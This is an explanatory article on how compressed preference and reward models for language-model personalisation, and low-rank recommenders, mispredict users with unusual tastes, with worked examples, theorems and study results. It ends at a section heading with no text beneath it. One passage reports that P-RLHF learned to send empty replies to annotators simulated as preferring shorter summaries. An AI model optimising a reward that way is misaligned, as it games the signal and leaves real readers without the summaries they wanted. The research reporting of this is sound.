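# How compressed preference models serve people with unusual preferences

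## What is a compressed preference model, and who are its tail users?

A compressed preference model predicts what many people will prefer by describing each of them with a handful of numbers. The numbers may be weights on a few shared axes of taste, shares in a few typical profiles, or the entries of a short vector that a neural network has learned. Recommender systems for films and shopping have long relied on such models. Since about 2023, researchers have also built them for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, so that one system can suit its answers to many users. These models are attractive because, once the shared part exists, they can estimate a new person's numbers from only a few choices. But they may mispredict the preferences of people whom the shared part describes badly. Such people are loosely called "tail users", a term that covers at least three situations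 with different causes.

### From comparisons to a language model

Developers rarely ask people to grade an answer on an absolute scale. They show a person a prompt and two responses, A and B, and record which one the person picks. From many such records they train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952, links these numbers to choices:

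P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. Training searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(x,chosen) − r(x,rejected)) over all comparisons.

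Developers then use the reward model to shape the language model's responses, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions, score its responses with the reward model, and adjust it towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the language model directly to the comparisons and leaves the reward implicit. A third method leaves the language model unchanged, generates several candidate answers and shows the user the one with the highest reward. With all three methods, errors about what a person prefers carry through to the responses that person reads.

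The most extreme form of compression is a single reward function for everyone. Li and colleagues prove that when several people judge the same pair, the best-fitting single reward reproduces the share of votes. If 70 people in 100 firmly prefer A, the fitted probability is 0.7, which is off by 0.3 for each member of the majority and by 0.7 for each member of the minority. A language model trained on this reward learns to write like A for all 100 people. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example, a 51 to 49 split. Always giving the more popular answer leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, while giving each answer in proportion to its popularity leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

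### Why designers compress

A separate reward model for each person, the obvious alternative, usually fails because each person provides too little data. Much of this research relies on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with language models and rated the replies. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 5.7 conversations per person. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had about 3.8 training examples per user after setting aside half of each person's data for testing, and its models represented each response as a list of 4,096 numbers. A separate model for each user would overfit, because countless settings of its 4,096 coefficients would fit four comparisons perfectly but give different predictions for a fifth.

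In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) compared their compressed model with a separate model for each user, using users simulated by language models. The separate models did poorly and needed about 25 times as much data to match the compressed one.

The case for compression weakens when each user supplies plenty of data. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets, one human and two simulated. Each dataset holds between 53,000 and 333,000 samples from only five to eight users. Individual reward models were a strong baseline, and the best method with shared parts beat them by at most 6%. Few real people supply that much data. The Reddit TL;DR dataset, in which workers compare summaries of forum posts, comes closest. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) reports 40 workers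 with about 3,750 comparisons each in that dataset, and 1,287 users with six dialogues each in PRISM.

Designers also have a theoretical reason to collect little data from each person. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, part of that bound remains however many comparisons each rater supplies. With a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each one comes from a newly sampled rater. This approach works well for learning what a population has in common, but it provides almost no information about any one person.

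### Three forms of compression

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, is the plainest design. Bose and colleagues took the idea from collaborative ranking, where a few hidden factors stand in for a huge table of users and items. In the notation of Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, the reward of user u is

r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)ᵀ V w_u

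Here x is the prompt and y is the response. A pretrained network, left unchanged, represents the two together as the embedding e(x,y), a list of d numbers. The raised T turns that list from a column into a row so that it can be multiplied by V. V is a table with d rows and K columns, and each column converts the embedding into one shared reward. The user's own list of K weights, w_u, has no negative entries and adds up to one, so the result is a weighted average of the K shared rewards.

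Suppose K is 2, and answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B on the first shared reward and 1 point lower on the second. A user with weights 0.9 and 0.1 has a net difference of 1.7 and prefers A with probability 85%. A user with weights 0.2 and 0.8 has a net difference of −0.4 and prefers A with probability 40%.

Training fits V and all users' weights together under the Bradley–Terry rule. For a new user, the developer freezes V and estimates only w_u. If d is 4,096 and K is 8, separate linear models for 1,000 people would need about 4.1 million coefficients. LoRe needs about 41,000, with eight for each person and the rest in V.

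Because weights can't be negative, if all K shared rewards put A ahead of B, then every user the model can describe prefers A. Eldagla and colleagues tested LoRe on 60 synthetic users with planted, often opposed tastes. With K at 1, LoRe correctly predicted 51% of held-out choices, which is no better than guessing. Their own variant, which allows negative weights, reached 89% with K at 1, and LoRe caught up when K was raised to 2. They also report that a preprocessing bug affected LoRe's published accuracies.

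A short list of weights doesn't rule out overfitting either, because V itself is large. Eldagla and colleagues tested LoRe on real comparisons from 200 participants in Community Alignment, a five-country dataset. It reproduced 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but predicted about 61% of new ones.

Other low-rank designs differ mainly in how they find the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues choose each question for a new user to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible, and report that 10 to 20 answers are enough. In their tests, which used PRISM prompts and labels from language models, adding more than about six shared rewards helped little.

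*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), named after "pluralistic alignment", gives each user an ideal point in a space of possible responses and predicts that the user will prefer whichever response is closer to it. The ideal point must be a mixture of K prototypes, which represent typical people. The weights are again non-negative and add up to one, so every user lies somewhere between the prototypes. The model needs only K weights to describe a new user, and K can be very small. PAL's main test on summaries used two prototypes. In a second version, the ideal point shifts with the prompt, and Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of the low-rank form. More recent prototype methods also use clustering. *P-GenRM* (2026), for example, gets its initial prototypes from K-means, which sorts users into K groups and takes the centre of each.

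In the third form, a neural network uses a short vector for each user, and the vector's entries don't have to correspond to anything we can name.

- In VPL, by Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, an encoder network turns a user's few comparisons into a probability distribution over such vectors, and the reward model takes a vector from it as an extra input.
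- P-RLHF, the method of Li and colleagues, learns a vector for each known user, either as a common part plus a personal offset or as a mixture of K cluster centres, and places it in front of the language model's input. A stranger gets the common part alone.
- GPO, by Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, trains a small separate network across many groups until it can predict a new group's preferences from a few examples, without any refitting.

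These designs date from 2023 and 2024 but remain the standard baselines. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares its method with VPL, GPO, PAL and LoRe, using two prototypes for PAL and eight shared rewards for LoRe.

### Three senses of "tail user"

Per-user accuracy is the usual measure of how well a model serves someone. It is the share of that person's held-out comparisons in which the model gives the chosen response the higher reward. Guessing scores 50%. An average over users can hide low accuracy for a few of them. For example, if accuracy is 70% for 95 people and 40% for five, the average is 68.5%. Accuracy for one person is also noisy when it is based on few comparisons. The median user had 15 held-out comparisons in the PRISM split that Eldagla and colleagues used. On 15 comparisons, a model with 60% long-run accuracy for someone will score below 50% more than one time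 in five.

Low accuracy therefore does not show whether anything about a person is unusual, or what it is. For example, an imaginary model could have two axes, length and formality, each with a positive or negative weight.

Ingrid is an off-axis user. She wants an answer to give the best case against her own opinion, and neither axis captures that. In the low-rank formula, her true taste is a direction in the embedding space, and most of it is residual, the part that no combination of V's columns can reproduce. Her taste is not rare, since hundreds of people in the training data share it, but the designer stopped at two axes, and length and formality explained more of the variation. The model still predicts 80% of her choices correctly in her test comparisons, because the longer answer usually contains the counter-argument and the model represents her as preferring long answers. It will mispredict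 her choice when the longer answer flatters her instead.

Whether a user is off-axis depends on the model as well as on the user. Tomasz is a low-support user. He likes short, formal answers, and almost nobody else in the data does, because the others who like short answers also like slang. But the model has axes for both length and formality, so a negative weight on length and a positive one on formality describe him exactly. After a dozen comparisons, it predicts his choices as well as anyone's. Under a prototype model whose two prototypes were "long and formal" and "short and casual", he would be off-axis and the predictions would be worse, since no mixture of those prototypes comes close to his preferences.

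Bea is a poorly fitted user. She likes long, casual answers, which is the most common taste in the data, and the model's axes represent it well. But she did her comparisons on a crowded train and often tapped at random, so the model predicts 53% of her choices. Adding another axis or more users like her would not raise that figure much.

Of the three conditions, researchers can directly observe only poor fit in real data. Low support depends on how they decide that two people are alike. To show that someone is off-axis, they would need to know the person's true preferences, which they know only if they assigned them, as Eldagla and colleagues did with synthetic users.

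Published studies often use a different measure. Dong and colleagues count users as a minority if they agree with the majority vote less than half the time. This comes close to low support, but a person can oppose the majority along an axis that the model represents well. The threshold can also miss conflict. In P-SOUPS, one of their simulated datasets, the users disagreed on every pair, but each agreed with the majority 51% to 59% of the time, so the dataset has no minority users by this definition.

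### Values, style and length

A comparison records which answer a person chose but not the reason. Someone may pick a reply about assisted dying because it puts individual choice first, or because it is shorter and has no bullet points, and the training label is the same either way. Misjudging a person's values is more serious than misjudging their taste in style, but most datasets mix the two kinds of preference.

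Simulated data tend to focus on style. The users in P-SOUPS differ in the expertise, informativeness and tone they want. Shenfeld and colleagues built their simulated users from traits such as a liking for long or short answers, and GPT-4's labels for the axes their model recovered included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". In PAL's test on Reddit summaries, preferences depended only on length, with the majority always wanting the longer summary and the minority the shorter. PAL predicted 92% of the choices of users it had not trained on, using ten comparisons from each. This is good evidence that it can locate people on one clean axis, but little evidence of how it would handle moral or political disagreement.

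Li and colleagues gave three of ten annotators a simulated preference for whichever summary was shorter, and P-RLHF learned to send those three empty replies. An empty reply best satisfies the simulated preference, but real readers who like brevity still want a summary.

In real data, length can be a poor predictor of preference. On 66,540 held-out comparisons from Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that word count predicted the chosen response 50.8% of the time and character count 49.6%. Zhao and colleagues came closer to studying values by testing GPO on survey questions about politics, religion and similar topics, mostly for whole demographic groups and countries. PRISM's prompts also often involve values, but its users' preferences can still be about how the model talks. Li and colleagues describe a PRISM conversation about drinking alcohol in which the user wanted the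 model to behave like a human friend.

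## Why does compression fit some people worse than others?

Developers usually choose the shared part of a compressed model to minimize the average error over all users. If most users are alike, this can produce a model that describes the majority almost perfectly and a few people not at all. In an imaginary population of 200 users, each user has a preference vector, two numbers for how much that user values two unrelated qualities in an answer, say brevity and humour. The vector is (1,0) for 190 users, who care only about brevity, and (0,1) for the other ten, who care only about humour. The developer has room for one shared axis.

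### The best single axis

Put the 200 vectors in a table M, with one row per user. A low-rank model with K axes replaces M with a table in which every row is a weighted sum of the same K vectors. The Eckart–Young theorem, which Carl Eckart and Gale Young published in 1936, gives the best replacement. It starts from the singular value decomposition, which splits any table into a sum:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

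Each v is an axis at right angles to all the others. The matching u lists where the users lie along that axis, and the singular value σ measures how much of the table the axis accounts for. The terms are ordered from largest σ to smallest. By the theorem, keeping the first K terms gives the smallest total squared error that any K axes can achieve, and that error equals the sum of the squared singular values in the dropped terms. *The Price of Fair PCA* (Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues, 2018) defines principal component analysis (PCA), the usual statistical tool for finding shared axes, as finding the K axes that minimize this error.

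In the example, σ₁² is 190 and σ₂² is 10. The best single axis is (1,0), and it captures 190/200, or 95%, of the total variation. The fit is excellent on average, with a mean squared residual of 10/200, or 0.05. But the majority's residual is zero, while each of the ten people in the minority has a squared residual of 1, so the axis captures none of their preferences. Their best weight on the brevity axis is zero, so the model gives every answer the same reward and, under the Bradley–Terry rule, predicts 50% for every comparison they make.

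A compromise axis would not lower the average. If the developer tilts the axis towards humour by an angle θ, the squared residual falls by sin²θ for each of the ten and rises by sin²θ for each of the 190. The total becomes 10 + 180 sin²θ, which is smallest with no tilt at all. (Reweighting and minimax objectives can choose a different axis, because they minimise something other than this average.)

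The ten would do better if their taste overlapped with the majority's. With vectors of (0.6,0.8), they would like brevity too, and the best axis would tilt by about 1.5 degrees and capture 38% of their vectors' squared length. They would also do better if they felt more strongly. A group's influence on the axis depends on the number of people in it multiplied by the square of how strongly they feel, so the axis would represent humour instead of brevity if the ten cared about humour more than 4.4 times as much as the others cared about brevity.

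Group size is only part of the explanation. Samadi and colleagues ran PCA on a set of face photographs and found higher error for women than for men, even when they sampled both equally. Two groups of equal size can vary along different directions, or one may need more axes than the other. To tell these cases apart, they compare each group's error under the shared axes with the lowest error it could have with the same number of axes of its own. Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, call this difference regret and note that ordinary PCA can leave some groups with high regret. The ten humour-lovers have a regret of 1 each, because one axis of their own would fit them perfectly. A group whose tastes point in every direction could have an equally large error but almost no regret, because different axes would barely reduce its error.

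The example assumes a model with no separate average, like LoRe's. PCA software usually subtracts the average user first. A model with an average and one axis would fit all 200 people exactly, because they have only two tastes between them and a straight line runs through any two points. Even in that model, the problem returns if the population contains a third taste that lies off the line.

### How a small group loses its cluster

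Clustering seems to avoid the problem, since two prototypes would fit the two groups perfectly. But real majorities vary. Suppose the 190 consist of two halves, 95 people each, at a distance a on either side of their shared mean. The ten lie at distance 1 from that mean, at right angles to the split. K-means chooses centres that minimise the total squared distance from each user to the nearest centre. With two clusters, it has two serious options:

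- It can isolate the ten and keep the majority together. The ten then cost nothing and each of the 190 is a from the centre, so the total cost is 190a².
- It can split the majority and merge the ten into one half. The other half costs nothing. Merging 95 people with ten others costs (95 × 10)/105 times the squared distance between them, which is 1 + a², so the total is about 9.05(1 + a²).

The second option gives a lower total error once a² exceeds 0.05, or a exceeds about 0.22. At that point the two halves of the majority are 0.45 apart, less than half the distance from the ten to the majority's mean. If a is 0.3, the total error is 17.1 when the ten are isolated and 9.9 when they are merged. The ten are one twentieth of the population but bear nine tenths of the error when merged.

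The threshold of 0.05 equals the ten users' share of the population. In general, a minority at distance 1 in this layout loses its cluster once a² exceeds its share. A group that makes up 1% of users loses its cluster once a exceeds 0.1, while a group that makes up 20% keeps its cluster until a reaches about 0.45.

Clustering researchers call this tendency towards clusters of similar size the uniform effect. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a paper on speech recognition, credits the observation to Xiong and colleagues in 2006 and describes the centres of small clusters drifting into the territory of large ones. *An Aposteriorical Clusterability Criterion for k-Means++ and Simplicity of Clustering* (2017) proves that, if a large cluster has enough points, the best solution can be to split it and share out a small one, even if the small one is far away. According to *Imbalanced Data Clustering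 using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024), fuzzy K-means, which lets people belong partly to several clusters, reportedly has an even stronger uniform effect.

Using more clusters can help. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) illustrates this with one large group and two small ones. K-means failed to recover the groups with three clusters, the true number. With six, it found both small groups and split the large one into four. In the 200-user example, a third cluster would be enough, but a more varied majority could be split into several more clusters before the ten users got their own.

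These results concern the geometry of clustering in general, and none comes from preference data. They matter for prototype models that start from K-means, such as P-GenRM.

### Weights that cannot be negative

LoRe requires weights to be non-negative and add up to one, a restriction the Eckart–Young solution doesn't have. With a single axis, the only weight LoRe permits is 1, so everyone gets the same reward function. The best one for the 200 users is their average, (0.95,0.05). The average squared error rises from 0.05 to 0.095, and the error for each of the ten rises from 1 to 1.8. The ten now get the majority's predictions at almost full strength instead of 50% predictions.

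The restriction does the most harm when people have opposite tastes. Suppose the ten disliked brevity, with vectors of (−1,0). A model with signed weights fits all 200 users exactly with one axis, by giving the majority a weight of 1 and the ten a weight of −1. If one answer scores 2 points higher than another for brevity, this model predicts that users in the majority will choose it 88% of the time and that the ten will choose it 12% of the time. The restricted model, using its best single reward, predicts 86% for everyone.

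Adding a column solves this. Eldagla and colleagues show that non-negative weights on two columns, v and −v, produce exactly the same reward functions as signed weights on v alone. If the weights must also add up to one, they can produce only multiples between −v and v, but training can make v longer. In general, K + 1 restricted columns can replace K signed axes. For example, three arrows at 120 degrees to one another can reach any point on a plane without negative weights. The restriction is therefore serious for models with one or two columns and minor for larger ones, which fits the synthetic test in which LoRe caught up at K = 2.

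Allowing negative weights makes the axes harder to interpret. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a developer can then mix the columns of V in any reversible way, adjust everyone's weights to match, and get the same predictions. The individual columns therefore have no fixed meaning.

### Three causes of a poor fit

The ten people discussed so far fit badly because the model has no axis for their preferences. Accuracy can be just as low when the system has too few comparisons to estimate a person's weights, or when training has shaped the shared axes mostly around the majority.

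Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, prove a bound in which all three appear. In their method, each user's reward model combines a low-rank part, which all users share, with numbers fitted to that user. The bound limits how much reward user i loses when the system acts on the learned model instead of the true one. Without constants and one logarithmic term, it is

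loss for user i ≤ √( C/(N·n·ν) + q/n + √(T/N)/ν + b_i )

Here N is the number of users and n is the number of comparisons from each.

- The term b_i is the user's own squared residual under the best K axes.
- The term q/n is the error in estimating the user's own numbers. There are q of them, and q grows in proportion to K.
- The other two terms come from error in the shared part. C measures how complex the family of models is, T is the sum of the squared singular values beyond the K-th, and ν is the K-th squared singular value divided by N.

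In the 200-user example with one axis, b_i is 0 for the majority and 1 for each of the ten, and ν is 0.95. Adding a second axis reduces b_i and T to zero, but it also lowers ν to 0.05, because only ten people provide any information about humour. That drop in ν alone makes the term with C 19 times as large. The formula is an upper limit with unknown constants, so it shows what the error can depend on but not how large it will be. Liu and colleagues also give a version for the average user that has no b_i. In that version, the missing axis affects the limit only through √(T/N)/ν, which is about 0.24 in the example, without the extra 1 that applies to each of the ten.

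Other guarantees rely on assumptions that rule out this difficulty. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) requires users to be "diverse", meaning that they spread fairly evenly over all K directions. In the example, an even spread over two axes would make σ₂² equal to 100, but it is 10.

Training can also neglect a rare taste when the model has room for it. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, argue that common preferences give more frequent and more consistent gradient signals, the corrections that adjust a model's parameters during training. For LoRe's formula, the correction to V from one comparison is proportional to

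(1 − p) Δ w_uᵀ

where Δ is the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and p is the probability that the model currently gives to the user's actual choice. If each user supplies 20 comparisons, the majority contributes 3,800 corrections per pass through the data and the ten contribute 200.

This imbalance need not last. Once the model fits the majority, the majority's corrections mostly cancel out, and corrections from the ten people can pull an unused axis towards humour. But developers often stop training when the error on validation data levels off, and the ten account for only 5% of that data. If their loss fell from 0.69 (pure guessing) to 0.35, the average loss across everyone would fall by 0.017. A penalty on large parameters can also outweigh such a small gain.

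How well compression fits each person also depends on how a developer weights comparisons. Bose and colleagues average the loss within each user first, so someone with five comparisons counts as much as someone with 500. Eldagla and colleagues pool all comparisons, so people who supply more data have more influence. With either method, 190 people still share one taste and ten share the other. Zhao, Ni and colleagues offer their argument to explain low accuracy among people with rare preferences, but a missing axis or scarce data could also cause it.

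### Why more axes can make the fit worse

A model with too few axes cannot produce some rankings at all, as work on recommender systems has shown. Adding a missing axis helps, but it also adds a weight that the system must estimate for every user. *Preference Completion* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) proved that learning a user-item table of rank r takes about r(1 + items/users) comparisons per user, up to logarithmic factors, so doubling the number of axes (the rank) roughly doubles the data needed. *Collaboratively Learning Preferences from Ordinal Data* (2015) splits the total error into estimation error, for the axes the model has, and approximation error, for whatever those axes miss. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) derived an error bound that grows with the square root of the rank.

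Data from other people cannot remove this loss. Park, Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can reduce a user's loss below the order of √(K/n), where n is the number of comparisons from that user. They find a similar trade-off for clusters: more clusters match people's tastes more closely but leave less data for each cluster.

A rough calculation for the 200 users assumes that the system knows the shared axes exactly, that answers differ independently in brevity and humour with a variance of 1, and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule. With n comparisons, each estimated weight then has a variance of about 4/n at best, so K axes add about 4K/n to each person's squared error.

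| Squared error | One axis, 20 comparisons | Two axes, 20 comparisons | One axis, 200 comparisons | Two axes, 200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 190 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Each of the ten | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.02 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

With 20 comparisons per user, adding the second axis cuts the ten's error by two thirds but raises the average error. The ten benefit once users supply about four comparisons each, but the average error falls only when they supply more than 80. Between those two points, a developer who picks the number of axes by average error will leave humour out. Bose and colleagues choose LoRe's K, between 2 and 50, by its performance on validation data, which could have the same effect.

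Extra axes do not always help the ten, however. If the developer adds four more that capture nothing about them, their error with 20 comparisons rises back to 1.20, the same as with one axis. Developers can limit such errors with regularisation, which pulls uncertain weights towards typical values, but those values are wrong for someone with an unusual taste.

Real data give some support to the concern about scarce comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues took 60 new users from Community Alignment, froze the shared part of their model and fitted only each person's own weights. With five comparisons per person, accuracy was 65.4%, against 66.6% when they gave everyone the population's shared preferences. That gap is about as large as its margin of error, but the personal weights did not help even with 50 comparisons. They may have fitted noise, or these users may have differed too little, in ways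 the model could represent, for personal weights to matter.

### Telling the causes apart

The simplest test is to collect more comparisons from the poorly fitted person while keeping the shared axes frozen. If accuracy rises to the level of other users, the problem was too little data. If it levels off below that, either the shared axes don't capture the person's preferences or the person's choices are partly random, as Bea's were on the train.

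When a compressed model fits someone poorly, a developer can check whether the shared axes are the problem by fitting a model to that person alone, using every number in the embedding instead of the K shared axes. If this model predicts new choices no better than the compressed one, then the choices are noisy or the embedding lacks the relevant information, and choosing different axes won't help. If it does clearly better, the person has a consistent preference that the shared axes miss.

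The model may have lacked room for that preference, or it may have had room and failed to use it. To find out which, the developer can retrain with the same number of axes, give more weight to comparisons from people with the rare taste, and check how the majority is affected. With only one axis, any gain for the ten comes at the majority's expense, but if there is a neglected second axis, training can turn it towards humour with very little loss to the 190. Adding an axis is a less reliable test because the new axis goes to the largest remaining source of variation, which may be a split within the majority. The ten would then see no improvement even though a missing axis was the cause.

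The free-model test is the hardest of these to run, because few people provide enough comparisons to fit the model. A developer could pool comparisons from people who share a rare taste, but would first have to identify them.

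## What have recommender systems shown about atypical users?

Designers of recommender systems have studied people with unusual preferences since at least 1999, and they usually have more data on each person than builders of reward models do. In one standard film dataset, users with at least 20 ratings average 159 each. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the choices of people with similar tastes, so it works badly for someone who has no close match.

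### Grey sheep and mainstream bias

Researchers call atypical users grey sheep. Grey sheep are users who only partly agree or disagree with any community of users, a definition that Gras, Brun and Boyer (2017), in *Can Matrix Factorization Improve the Accuracy of Recommendations*, credit to a paper by Mark Claypool and colleagues about an online newspaper. Claypool's paper appears in the programme of SIGIR's *Workshop on Recommender Systems* (1999). *A Survey of Collaborative Filtering Techniques* (Su and Khoshgoftaar, 2009) lists grey sheep among the main challenges of collaborative filtering.

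The meaning of "grey sheep" has since drifted. Gras, Brun and Boyer (2016), in *Identifying Grey Sheep Users in Collaborative Filtering*, presume that some badly served users belong to a small community with unusual preferences, which is close to low support. Sánchez-Moreno, López Batista and colleagues (2020), in *A session-based song recommendation approach involving user characterization*, use the term for people who listen mainly to rarely played songs. But these listeners may share their taste with thousands of others, and someone who rates only blockbusters may still agree with nobody about them.

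A 2017 experiment by Gras and colleagues shows how badly a recommender can serve people with unusual preferences. They scored how unusual each person's ratings were in MovieLens 20M, a public set of 20 million film ratings, and labelled the most unusual 6% of users "grey sheep". They trained a standard model with 20 dimensions on everyone. On a scale from 0.5 to 5 stars, the median prediction error was 1.18 for grey sheep and 0.78 for other users. Most grey sheep had larger errors than three quarters of the other users. The median for everyone together was 0.80, which hardly reflects the grey sheep's larger errors.

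The grey sheep averaged 103 ratings each, so short histories are unlikely to explain the gap. But part of the gap comes from how Gras and colleagues chose the group. A model that learns mostly from other people's ratings will tend to mispredict someone whose ratings of the same films differ sharply from theirs.

In *Leave No User Behind*, Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2021) define mainstream bias as the tendency to give better recommendations to people with mainstream tastes. They distinguish it from popularity bias, which is the tendency to recommend popular items too often and is not a measure of how well a system serves different users. Their non-mainstream users include people who seek out rarely visited items and people who dislike what most others like. A compressed model with signed weights can represent someone who dislikes the usual favourites, but it may need another axis to represent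 someone with a niche interest.

### Small models favour popular items

Matrix factorisation, the simplest compressed recommender, scores items the same way a low-rank reward model scores responses. It represents each item with d numbers and combines them using the user's own d weights.

Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, varied the number of dimensions, d, on data from MovieLens 20M, the Million Song Dataset and the product-review site Epinions. They tried 64 to 4,096 dimensions for the films and songs, and 8 to 512 for Epinions, which has far fewer items.

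On all three datasets, the models with few dimensions recommended much more popular items. They also had lower recall, which measures how many of a user's held-out favourites appear in the recommended list. On the film dataset, recall stopped improving at about 1,024 dimensions, while popularity bias was lowest at 512. On the song and Epinions datasets, recall kept improving at high dimensions.

On the film and Epinions datasets, Ohsaka and Togashi also measured catalogue coverage, the share of all items that appear in at least one user's list. Models with more dimensions could reach higher coverage, and some pairs of models had almost the same recall but very different coverage. A developer who looked only at recall could reasonably choose the smaller model to save memory, which would leave many items out of every user's list.

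The choice also affects later training data, because people mostly react to what a system shows them. Ohsaka and Togashi simulated this loop with the films and songs:

1. They trained a model on half of each user's recorded choices.
2. The model recommended 50 new items to each user.
3. They added the recommendations that matched the user's other recorded choices to the training data.
4. They retrained the model and repeated the process.

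Models with more dimensions found the remaining choices faster, and their advantage was much larger when Ohsaka and Togashi counted by item instead of by user. The 64-dimension song model kept collecting data from users, but only on a small proportion of the songs. On the films, models with 128 and 256 dimensions did worse than the 64-dimension model in the first round, which is the only round standard offline tests cover, and better afterwards.

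These results are based on real catalogues and histories, although the loop is simulated. Most of the measures describe items, and none of the results separates typical from atypical users. Low coverage could mean that fans of obscure films are recommended blockbusters, or that everyone misses the one or two obscure films they would have enjoyed. Only the first would necessarily imply mainstream bias.

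### How many rankings can a model express?

Ohsaka and Togashi also prove that a model with few dimensions can produce only a limited number of rankings. With one dimension, each item has a single number, and a user's number determines only whether the items are ranked from highest to lowest or from lowest to highest. Every user therefore gets one of two rankings.

With more dimensions, a user with vector q ranks item i above item j when q·(v_i − v_j) is positive, where v_i and v_j are the items' vectors. Users for whom the two items tie lie on a flat boundary through the origin, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Every pair of items has such a boundary, and together the boundaries cut the space of possible users into regions. Everyone in the same region gets the same ranking, so counting regions gives a limit:

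number of complete rankings ≤ 2 × [C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d−1)], where m = n(n−1)/2 − 1

Here n is the number of items and C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. Four items have 24 possible orders, but a two-dimensional model can produce at most 12 of them. Twenty items have about 2.4 billion billion orders, and a two-dimensional model can produce at most 380 of them, no matter how many users it has.

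At most n^(2d) complete rankings are possible. For lists of the top K items, the limit is n^min(K,2d), where K is the length of the list, not the number of shared rewards. Ohsaka and Togashi also prove that, for suitably placed items, the number of rankings grows exponentially with d.

The same reasoning gives an even lower limit for LoRe. With two shared rewards, LoRe has one free weight for each user. As that weight moves from 0 to 1, any two answers can swap places at most once. Twenty candidate answers to a prompt form 190 pairs, so LoRe can rank them in at most 191 orders.

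A low limit on how many rankings a model can produce doesn't prove that the model fits any real person badly. Most of the missing rankings may describe tastes that nobody has, and others may differ from an available ranking only near the bottom, where no user looks. Ohsaka and Togashi acknowledge that their bound does not show which particular sets of rankings a model can represent.

Suppose film C lies exactly halfway between two popular films, A and B, in the model's space, so that every user's score for C is the average of their scores for A and B. If a person prefers both A and B to a group of obscure films, the model must also rank C above the whole group, even if the person hates C. Ohsaka and Togashi's other theorem shows that this happens to every item in a cone-shaped region around the popular ones, and that the region grows as more popular or obscure items are added to the comparison.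 This partly explains why popular items, and items like them, crowd out obscure ones.

### How a minority's tastes can disappear

Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, prove a result directly about users in matrix completion. In this setting, a recommender knows only some entries in a table of users and items, and fills in the rest by finding the lowest-rank table that agrees with every known entry.

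On a hypothetical book site, most readers have no interest in poetry, but a minority like only poetry. By chance, the site has no record of a minority reader liking a poetry book, so every known entry in the poetry columns of its ratings table is zero. Filling the blanks in those columns with zeros does not increase the table's rank, so the completed table can show that nobody likes poetry. The site then has no reason to recommend poetry and never collects the ratings that would correct the mistake.

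The proof needs three assumptions:

- The two groups' tastes do not overlap at all.
- Every known rating that a minority user has given to a minority item is zero.
- When several tables have the lowest possible rank, the recommender chooses the one with the most zeros.

The assumption about known ratings is strict, since the proof would no longer apply if even one like from a minority reader were recorded. But Fedorova and colleagues give an example in which the recommender needs to miss only two of 100 entries. They also describe cases where the groups overlap somewhat and the outcome is the same.

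Fedorova and colleagues' main model starts from a complete table, with no ratings missing, and drops every component whose singular value is below a cutoff. If all the majority's components are above the cutoff and all the minority's are below it, the model keeps the majority's tastes in full and loses the minority's completely. Among the 200 users who valued brevity or humour, for example, any cutoff between about 3.2 and 13.8 removes humour. If the majority is varied, there may be no cutoff that separates the groups, because the majority's weakest components can be smaller than the minority's strongest. Fedorova and colleagues also assume that the recommender breaks ties in favour of popular items, so minority users get the majority's favourites.

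Fedorova and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from Goodreads, a site where people record and review books. They fine-tuned a small language model to recommend young-adult books, and it mostly suggested popular books to readers who would have preferred niche ones. They then changed the training data to simulate many fans of popular books deliberately adding niche titles to their shelves. Recommendations improved significantly for the targeted niche readers, and overall accuracy changed very little. The study shows that the problem can occur with real reading histories and that changing other people's data can reduce it. It doesn't test the proof, because the recommender was a language model and not a matrix-completion system.

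### Two causes and a remedy

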